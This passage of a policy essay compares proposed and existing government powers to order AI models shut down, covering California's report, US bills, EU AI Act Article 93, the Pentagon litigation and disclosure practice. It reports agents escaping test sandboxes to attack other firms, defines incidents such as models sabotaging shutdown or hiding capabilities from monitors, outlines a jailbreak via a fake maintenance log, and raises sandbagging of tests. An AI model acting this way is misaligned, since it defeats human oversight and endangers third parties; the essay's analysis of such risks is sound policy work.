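An order also achieves nothing if the operator can't carry it out. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast. Both organisations support Lieu's bill, and his office cites a poll in which 86% of voters backed a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll shows support for making companies build an off switch, but whether an official should be able to use it before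 the company has had a hearing is a harder question.

### California's emergency order

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to build a kill switch. But on 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*. He was responding to several incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their testing environments and attacked other companies. He gave the agencies until 16 November and suggested that he might call a special session of the legislature.

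The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment and regulation. Newsom's office summarises the recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

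Under the proposal, the state could order a shutdown if it had a credible reason to expect an imminent catastrophic risk or a major loss-of-control event. It would also have to find that the company could not or would not act. The order would take effect immediately and remain in force while a court reviewed it.

"Credible reason to expect" is a fairly low bar. It would let the state act before anyone was hurt, on evidence that might not prove the danger in court, such as a whistleblower's account. The word "imminent" limits the power more, since it should rule out an order based on what a model might do after another year of development.

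The condition that the company cannot or will not act protects a company that fixes the problem as soon as it hears about it. It also gives officials a reason to share at least some of their evidence, because they can hardly accuse a company of refusing to deal with a danger it has not heard about.

The condition is less clear when the operator looks at the evidence and honestly disagrees. Anthropic kept Fable 5 running because it thought Amazon's jailbreak was minor. A state official could call that unwillingness to act, and Anthropic could answer that there was nothing serious to act on. If disagreement counts as unwillingness, the condition does not protect an operator that is right about its own model.

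Companies would have to prepare for an order. The governor's summary describes "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting models down, which the full report sets out in layers, with a role for suppliers. Several layers make sense because any one control can fail. Suppliers matter most when the operator cannot act, for example if a model has copied itself onto rented machines that the operator no longer controls. The owner of those machines could still switch them off, but this would disable the system rather than halt it, so it is better kept as a last resort.

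A company could, by contrast, contest an ordinary corrective order before complying. A developer that has fallen behind on its safety paperwork does not need to be shut down overnight. But officials can take away the operator's right to argue first by calling a dispute an emergency.

California has no intelligence agency, so its evidence is less likely than federal evidence to be secret from the operator. Under SB 53, developers already report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Newsom has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that check AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Evidence gathered in these ways would often come from the operator itself or from testers with access to its models. A whistleblower's report could still contain evidence the operator has not seen.

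The report also recommends giving the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The state could use this power to restrict how a company develops AI before anything had gone wrong.

None of these new powers exists yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement the recommendations, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for risk managers.

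### A federal power that begins with an incident

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the orders through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It covers companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

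Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event qualify if they happen outside structured testing:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
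- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Under the bill, the Secretary could order a shutdown only after finding that something had already happened. Supporters and journalists have described a broader power. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) refers to models "that the government deems too dangerous". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which backs the bill, says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risks only where it describes the graduated measures that companies might have to be ready to take.

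The bill allows an order only after an incident, which fits poorly with the argument that some harms cannot be undone. Lieu says the bill is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), but if the first incident is the catastrophe, the order would come too late. The bill also offers no way to stop an operator from publishing dangerous weights before an incident. The provisions on concealment and sabotage are more useful as early warnings, because they don't require anyone to have been hurt.

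Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the Fable 5 order, but the Secretary probably could not have used the bill in either case. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5, and there is no public evidence that anyone used the jailbreak to cause deaths or large losses. A user who prompts a model to bypass its filters is also different from a model that pursues its own goal.

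The Hugging Face attack comes closer, because agents that break into another company's systems look like a clear loss of control. But Lieu's office says the model "escaped its testing sandbox", so OpenAI could argue that the incident was part of structured testing. The Secretary could reply that a test ends when the model leaves its controlled environment, which seems the better reading. It is also uncertain whether the bill covers experimental models that a company has not offered to anyone else. The posted text is dated 13 July, so Lieu may have settled most of it before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The Secretary could later extend the law to more companies and systems, but could not broaden its definition of an incident.

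An order would have to be proportionate, and might suspend particular accounts or shut down the whole system. The operator would have to save the model's weights and operating records, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would then check. The operator may need the saved records during the review to show that the order was a mistake.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order, so a model could stay off for months while the judges considered the case.

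A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, a company with $500 million in annual AI revenue, the minimum to qualify, would owe a full year's AI revenue after 25 days. The Secretary would have to offer the company a hearing before fining it, but not before stopping its model.

The bill does not entitle the operator to see the evidence. The Secretary would have to send Congress a report on the determination behind the order, but could keep that report from the operator. This is a serious gap, because the Director of National Intelligence would advise on the decision and might well supply classified material. The operator would have 48 hours to write an appeal, and could do little to answer an accusation it cannot examine.

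### The SAFE AI Act and its rivals

Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, the bill would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This trigger could cover a danger that has not yet caused an incident, so it fits the argument about irreversible harm better than Lieu's trigger does.

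The announcement also promises "due process" but doesn't explain what that would mean for an emergency stop. It doesn't name the official who would decide or the court that would review the decision, and it gives no time limit. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking expert advice on the legislative text, so these details may change.

Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", which means states could adopt stronger rules. California and a federal agency might then both have the power to stop the same model. That would help if one of them missed a danger, but the operator would have to satisfy both, and either could stop the model by mistake.

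A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, also includes an emergency authority. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the Act would override state law in three areas, so California's plans may depend partly on which federal bill succeeds. H.R. 9917, like any other bill, will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

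### The European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn

The European Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. A case could begin with a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request documents, and under Article 92 it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

The Commission may then open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. Otherwise it can request particular safety measures, or ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses such a request can face a fine under the Act of up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

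The Act sets a stricter condition for some milder measures than for withdrawal. The Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models) only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 requires only that a request for withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". The general EU principle that official measures must be proportionate should prevent the Commission from requesting withdrawals lightly, but the article's wording gives the Commission wide discretion.

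The company's main protection is Article 94, which gives it the procedural rights in an existing EU regulation on product safety checks. The Commission must give the exact grounds for a measure and normally allow the company at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act without waiting, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. European law therefore allows a stop before a hearing as an exception, whereas Lieu's bill makes it the normal procedure.

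The Commission could state its exact grounds without handing over the evidence. For example, it could tell a company that its model helps people make a particular kind of weapon without revealing who had discovered this or how. The company would then know what to test. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June gave much less detail than that.

The table compares the four powers. Only Article 93 is law.

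| | California report | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act outline | Article 93, EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Proposal; needs legislation | Proposal; introduced July 2026 | Proposal; text still in preparation | Law; enforceable since August 2026 |
| **Trigger** | Credible reason to expect imminent catastrophe or major loss of control, and the company cannot or will not act | A covered incident has occurred | "Serious and immediate danger" | "Necessary and appropriate" |
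| **Who decides** | The state | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not named in the announcement | European Commission |
| **Duration** | In force pending court review | No limit | Not given in the announcement | No fixed limit |
| **Penalty** | No figure in the governor's list of proposals | Up to $20 million a day | Civil penalties, amount not announced | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
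| **Review** | By a court, after the stop | By the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | "Due process", without details | Hearing first unless urgent; EU courts afterwards |
| **Showing the operator the evidence** | Not in the governor's list of proposals | No duty to do so | Not mentioned in the announcement | Must state exact grounds; no express duty to hand over all the evidence |

### Whether anyone can define an emergency in advance

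Critics complain that these powers are too vague. Klaassen and Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what the order would cover and what would justify it. Bureau of AI similarly objects that the triggers in California's plan and the SAFE AI Act depend on an official's judgement rather than on anything measurable.

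Some supporters of a shutdown power also want clearer rules for using it. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed Lieu's bill, but its policy principles call for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting or pausing a model. An operator that knows the trigger can watch for it and act before the government has to. Judges also need a standard for reviewing the order, since they will struggle to overturn it if the law requires only that an official saw a danger.

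The drafters' best reply is that nobody can list emergencies in advance. AI models are quickly gaining new abilities, and a list that Congress writes this year may leave out next year's worst danger. Jacobs says her proposal is "built to adapt as the technology changes". Lieu's bill is good evidence for this, because its sponsors did write a list, and that list may not cover either of the incidents they cited in support of the bill.

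A broad trigger can cover a danger that no legislator foresaw, but it can also cover a flaw like the one in Fable 5, which an official considers alarming and the operator considers trivial. California's requirement that the danger be imminent helps a little. It would help more if the state also had to explain what would happen, how soon, and why a smaller measure would not be enough. Officials can do this even for a kind of emergency that nobody has seen before.

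The reply also doesn't cover the rest of the procedure, because lawmakers don't need to foresee the next emergency to decide who can issue an order, when it expires, or what the operator gets to see. Lieu's bill already names the official, sets deadlines for the company's appeal and caps the fines. Its sponsors could add an expiry date for orders and a duty to disclose as much of the evidence as possible, and neither would slow an emergency order.

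## The position that a stop needs published standards and stated reasons

Many critics of the June order accept that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model. They object to officials doing so without a published rule about what counts as dangerous, or without telling the operator how its model broke the rule. On the evening of the order, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive had made a similar argument two days before the order.

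### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill many people if badly built. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, he proposes rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator. A qualified third party would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse a release. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

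The details are in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. In one version, a government agency would look for four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
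- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests that legislators could restrain the agency by making it sue the developer instead of issuing orders itself, forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk, and requiring it to hold equally capable models to the same standards. In an imminent catastrophe, the agency might impose temporary measures that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

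If all of this had been law in June, Amazon's report could not have justified a stop by itself, because evaluators cannot have a financial interest in the developer and Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic. Officials could have sent the jailbreak to Fable 5's evaluator and asked whether it changed the evaluator's assessment. If the evaluator had agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor, both models would have stayed online. If it had disagreed, officials would have had an independent finding to show a judge.

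The ban on an agency acting on its own assessment would also restrain an honest agency that knows something the evaluator doesn't. If an informant revealed that a criminal group was using a model to attack hospitals, the agency would have to persuade the evaluator before it could act. Temporary measures might let it act sooner, but only if it could use them without first finding one of the four violations, and Anthropic does not settle whether it could.

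Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting official discretion. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court when it published the proposal, and such limits would have helped it two days later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, or frightening scenarios as marketing. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed the June order on Amodei's "fear mongering", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

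The accusation about dominance is fairly weak because the rules would exempt small developers. A better reason for suspicion is that developers would hire their own evaluators and might choose lenient ones. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, at least in high-stakes cases.

People without Anthropic's commercial interest have reached similar conclusions. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the June order a "standardless export letter" and argued that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must provide "meaningful standards and a defined process". He had filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but he also thought the June order had a plausible legal basis. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation, also said the episode strengthened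 the case for Congress to act.

### The argument from pretext

Suppose an official orders a model offline and gives "national security" as the only reason. The official might have found a terrible flaw or might want to punish the company for a political quarrel, and nobody outside the government can tell which. If the order named a flaw, that reason might still be dishonest, but outsiders could check whether the flaw exists, how serious it is, and whether a rival's model has the same flaw and is still online.

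The June order looked suspicious for this reason. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that a genuine security rule would have applied to the whole industry.

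The officials' innocent explanation was that they thought only a Mythos-class model was dangerous enough to restrict. But without a published standard, nobody could check whether they would have treated another company's equally capable model the same way. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the Commerce Department could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat, how to fix it, and whether other models were likely to have the same problem.

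The government says it did have a reason, the risk evaluation that its export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, cited to Congress. Kessler also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global. He may be right that extra rules would not have made anyone safer in June. But officials who keep the evaluation to themselves cannot use it to reassure anyone who suspects their motives.

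### What happened when the Pentagon had to give reasons

The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk is a useful test of the argument from pretext, because the government had to defend its reasons in two courts. The decision was not a stop, however, because the public could still use Claude, the company's AI model.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in separate courts.

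Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once it was running on military systems. The government's lawyers backed away from this concern and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

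The government's remaining reason was a loss of "trust", which it attributed partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet right after applying the label, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and telling the company that the two sides were "very close". Lin concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against a critic.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion, the majority held that the second law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but the judges replied that it still shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. They also rejected the retaliation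 claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulating AI.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, similarly says the law could be used to coerce suppliers.

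The Pentagon's defenders say the military can't depend on a supplier that keeps control over how its product is used. Thayer (2026) makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, but agrees with Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

Neither ruling is necessarily final. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to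 rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The California case shows why stated reasons are valuable. Because the government had put its reasons in writing, Lin could compare them with the evidence, which did not support the main one. The appeals court's ruling shows that reasons are not enough if the standard is very broad, since a published standard protects an operator only if some models clearly fall outside it. Every developer shapes its models through training, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could probably apply the label to any developer that insisted on limits the Pentagon disliked.

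### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The severity scale that Anthropic was drafting with other companies in June would give developers and governments a common way to measure a jailbreak. The outline Anthropic published on 30 June has four criteria: the first two describe what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, and the other two describe how soon it could cause trouble.

To see how the scale might work, suppose a researcher discovers that pasting a fake maintenance log into a prompt makes a model write working attacks on one brand of water-pump controller. Weaker models can't write these attacks. The trick works on the first try, and only the researcher and her employer know about it. Anthropic's outline doesn't assign numbers, so the scores below, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), are invented for this example.

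| Criterion | What it measures | Invented jailbreak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | No weaker model can write the attacks | 3 |
| **Breadth** | How many kinds of attack it unlocks | One brand of controller | 1 |
| **Ease of weaponisation** | How little effort it takes to turn into an attack | Works on the first try | 3 |
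| **Discoverability** | How easily someone could find or obtain it | Two parties know about it | 1 |

The total is 8 out of 12, but a jailbreak that scored 2 on everything would also get 8 and might be much less worrying than an easy way to attack water supplies. If someone posted the fake log online, discoverability would rise to 3 and the total to 10, even though the model hadn't changed. To use the scale as a threshold for stopping models, governments would need to decide how to combine the scores and what score is too high, and Anthropic's outline doesn't specify either. Anthropic planned to use the scale to decide how quickly it should respond to a jailbreak.

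The scale could still have helped in June. Amazon's jailbreak scores low on capability gain if Anthropic's tests are right, because weaker models could do the same things. It now scores high on discoverability, because news outlets have printed the wording. Officials who thought it was dangerous could have argued that the same wording would also unlock harder attacks, and engineers could have tested that. This would have been a better argument than one about whether a jailbreak was "narrow" or a "cyber weapon".

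The outline was a draft when Anthropic published it, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. Anthropic invited other developers to join and said it would share more details soon. Some of the drafters have a stake in the result because they would help decide how serious the flaws in their own products are.

The scale also leaves out much that matters to a decision to stop a model, including how reliable the evidence is, how many people an attack could hurt, and what users would lose if the model went offline. It covers only dangers that begin with a user tricking a model. It can't rate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because that danger came from the models themselves. It also can't rate stolen weights or a spy at an approved company, who wouldn't need a jailbreak.

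Anthropic's wider proposal covers some of these dangers. It would require developers to test for loss of control, and to report a model that deceived them to escape monitoring if the deception greatly increased the risk of catastrophe. But it has no comparable scale for judging how serious such an incident is.

### A threshold the company cannot see

President Trump's executive order of 2 June is a difficult case for the position that standards should be published. Under the order, a model that reaches certain benchmarks becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer is supposed to work with the government and selected partners on security. Developers can also volunteer their models for up to 30 days of government review before release. Forrest (2026) explains in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* that officials had yet to develop the benchmarks and might never publish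 them, because they would be classified.

Reaching the benchmark does not by itself stop a model. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's process. A company that didn't know its model had reached the secret benchmark could therefore release the model without a review and then receive a letter like the one Anthropic got.

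The process has other gaps. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center asks what would happen if the 30 days ran out while officials and the developer still disagreed about a model's safety. It also notes that the order gives the Commerce Department only an advisory role in designing the tests. Yet Commerce restricted Fable 5 before the tests could have been ready.

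A company can't check its model against a secret threshold before release, or work out how strong its safeguards need to be. It also can't tell whether officials are applying the same threshold to its competitors, so it may still suspect that a stop is a pretext. These problems remain even if the threshold is a good one, as it may be if government testers know about dangers that public tests miss.

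Supporters of secrecy can reply that publishing the threshold would show attackers what to look for. If officials announced concern about models that can break into a certain power-grid controller, hackers would learn that the controller was worth attacking. Publishing the test questions could help them even more, since some might amount to instructions for an attack. Developers could also game any questions they had seen.

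These are good reasons to keep the questions secret, but they don't justify hiding the whole standard. Driving examiners tell learners which skills they will need without revealing the route. Officials could likewise say that a model crosses the line if it can break into a well-defended company network without expert help. This would tell attackers very little, because developers' advertising already shows them which models are worth misusing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* announces that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

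Officials could also tell a developer which kind of test its model failed, and by how much, without revealing the questions. An independent evaluator with security clearance could then check that the agency had used the same pass mark for every company. This check would answer much of the argument from pretext. Anthropic would let developers remove dangerous details from their public reports if they explained what kind of information they had removed, and Congress could apply the same rule to the government.

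This works less well when the evidence doesn't come from a test. If an informant says a hostile state is using a model, officials have no score to share. Congress could still list "credible evidence of use by a hostile state" as a ground for a stop, and require officials to name the ground they are relying on. A judge might be able to examine the evidence in secret. The operator couldn't question the informant, but it would know what kind of danger to look for. If officials had named a ground in June, Anthropic would have known whether to search its records for a suspicious Mythos user or keep testing Amazon's jailbreak.

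## The position that outsiders should warn and leave the decision to the operator

Even under a published standard, an official can stop a company's working model when the company thinks the official is wrong. Some critics don't want anyone outside the company to have that power. They think an outsider who finds a danger should tell the operator, share as much evidence as possible, and leave the decision to the people who built the system. No amount of undisclosed evidence would then justify a stop, so nobody would have to settle how much is enough.

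The operator usually knows its system best and can often find a smaller fix than a shutdown. Few officials have comparable expertise. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes the National Security Agency as the only federal agency able to test top models by attacking them. That seems unfair to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has evaluated dozens of models, but most departments would still have to rely on someone else's judgement before ordering a stop.

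Companies also often do what officials ask without being ordered to. Anthropic cut off SK Telecom's access to Mythos Preview at the White House's request. It also dropped a plan to give more companies access when the White House said no, although the White House's legal authority to do so was unclear, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a commentary from before the June order. But Anthropic refused to take Fable 5 offline in June until the government ordered it to. Complying with the first two requests would have lost it some customers, while complying with the third meant losing its best public product, so requests may work mainly when a company would lose little by granting them.

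Warnings may also work because the government has other ways to hurt a company. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that officials can make cooperation on testing a condition of selling to federal agencies. A company that agrees under that pressure may not have been persuaded by the warning.

### Coordinated disclosure

Software security has relied on warnings for decades, through a practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately, with enough detail to reproduce the problem, and sets a deadline. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Once the maker has sent customers a fix, the researcher publishes the details so that others can learn from them. If the maker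 does nothing, the researcher can publish anyway, which gives the maker a strong reason to act even though nobody can order it to.

The NSA supports this approach. In 2026, the agency and partners including Japanese and Dutch cybersecurity centres released guidance on setting up a disclosure programme.

Much of the practice carries over to AI models. Someone who finds a jailbreak can send the prompts to the operator, who can reproduce the problem and block it. This is easier with a hosted model than with ordinary software, because the operator can update its safeguards for every user at once. If the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, the finder can warn them all before publishing, as researchers do when many products share a faulty component.

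The 90-day deadline for publishing a software flaw is harder to apply to AI. A software maker can usually correct the faulty code, but an operator may only be able to make a jailbreak work less often, and doing so blocks some harmless requests. If the jailbreak helps people make weapons and the operator has no good fix by the deadline, publishing it would endanger the public. The operator knows this, so it has less reason to fear the deadline. An intelligence agency with classified evidence may be unable to publish at all. If the model's weights have been published, no fix will reach the copies people have already saved.

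Disclosure also works best when the maker can check the finding. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can verify the HAWK attack by running the code on a smaller version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack is a subtler improvement in speed, which takes experts to check. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had to order them to withdraw it, though it helped that HAWK was not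 yet in use.

Disputes over models are often about how serious a flaw is. Anthropic and the White House agreed in June that Amazon's wording got past Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed about whether that mattered. In software, someone who finds a flaw can end such an argument by publishing it and letting customers decide whether to keep using the product. That is a poor remedy when the people at risk are not customers. For example, a hospital can't protect itself from hackers by cancelling its own subscription to the model they use.

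Coordinated disclosure fails when the operator is the danger, because it assumes that the maker wants the flaw fixed. A state that trains a model to attack power grids already knows what the model can do, so it would learn from a warning only that someone is watching. A company whose managers have hidden a bad test result might respond to a warning by looking for the whistleblower.

### Favouritism and insiders

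Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, thought the White House's veto on wider access to Mythos did little harm in itself. But he warned that arbitrary, informal decisions favour insiders and the well connected, and can be worse than formal regulation. His institute also opposed a reported plan to make developers get approval before release, saying it would raise "barriers to entry" and be "ripe for abuse" under any administration.

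The worry about insiders is plausible. A large company can afford lobbyists and staff with security clearances, and it may already be helping officials test models. A start-up that receives a stop order may not know whom to call. An established company could also report a smaller rival's flaws to officials while describing its own as minor.

However, neither Chilson nor his institute concludes that governments should only warn. The institute wants Congress to pass a national framework for AI. Chilson's objection also applies to private requests, since the veto he criticised was informal and Anthropic went along with it. Replacing orders with requests could make favouritism harder to detect, because a request may leave no document for a competitor or a judge to examine.

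Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, is another critic who does not fully hold this position. According to Mowshowitz, Ball thinks that releasing models only when the White House happens to approve is one of the worst possible systems, and he opposes almost all regulation of technology. But he makes an exception for catastrophic risks from AI, and has co-written a New York Times essay calling for guardrails on AI development. Ball therefore disagrees with supporters of a stop power mostly about procedure and which dangers count as catastrophic.

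### Companies that fear a stop may say less

Governments rely on companies to give them access for much of what they know about models. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wants "access to all the models", but the government's testing programme is voluntary, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). A company that expects the results to be used against it may decline to take part. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post raised a worse possibility, that developers would now have "a strong incentive to sandbag", meaning to make a model do badly on tests so that it looks less dangerous.

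The government doesn't have to be equally open in return. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office notes that President Trump's June executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share classified test results with developers. It argues that open findings help researchers. A company could therefore give the NSA its model, hear nothing about the results, and later receive an order based on them.

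So far there is little sign that the June order made Anthropic more secretive. As part of the settlement, the company promised government testers earlier access to its models, and a few months later it reported a discovery that officials found alarming. But Anthropic wanted the restrictions lifted and knew that officials could bring them back, so it had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Outsiders also can't tell how many discoveries companies have chosen not to report.

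Laws can require some reports, as California's SB 53 does for serious incidents. Such laws weaken the argument but don't defeat it, because an engineer who suspects a problem can still avoid running the test that would confirm it.

### A request to pause cryptography research

In the second half of 2026, US officials reportedly asked, rather than ordered, AI companies to stop some of their research. VandeHei reports that at least three developers had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The developers had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The private talks had been going on since the summer.

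The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this work and limit any further research to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. A Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) says that the NSA also asked Google and that all three companies complied. Its sources said Anthropic paused in October and Google in November.

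Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not confirm any of this in their joint statement of 5 December. They say that while testing unreleased models, their researchers separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say they promptly told the government and have since restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" encryption standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

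The statement neither announced nor denied a pause. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That would be an odd way to support a pause, and may be a polite objection to one. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) writes that on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI. VandeHei had already written that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Evidence for the request's existence and terms therefore still comes from unnamed sources.

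This case differs from the June order because the companies had supplied the findings that worried the government. They knew exactly what their own models had discovered. But the NSA may have known several things that they did not:

- *How the findings fit together.* Anthropic and OpenAI worked separately, so the agency may have been the first to see both results. Two modest advances can be more worrying if one fills a gap in the other.
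- *Its own test results.* The Times reported that the NSA had spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards, and had kept the results closely guarded.
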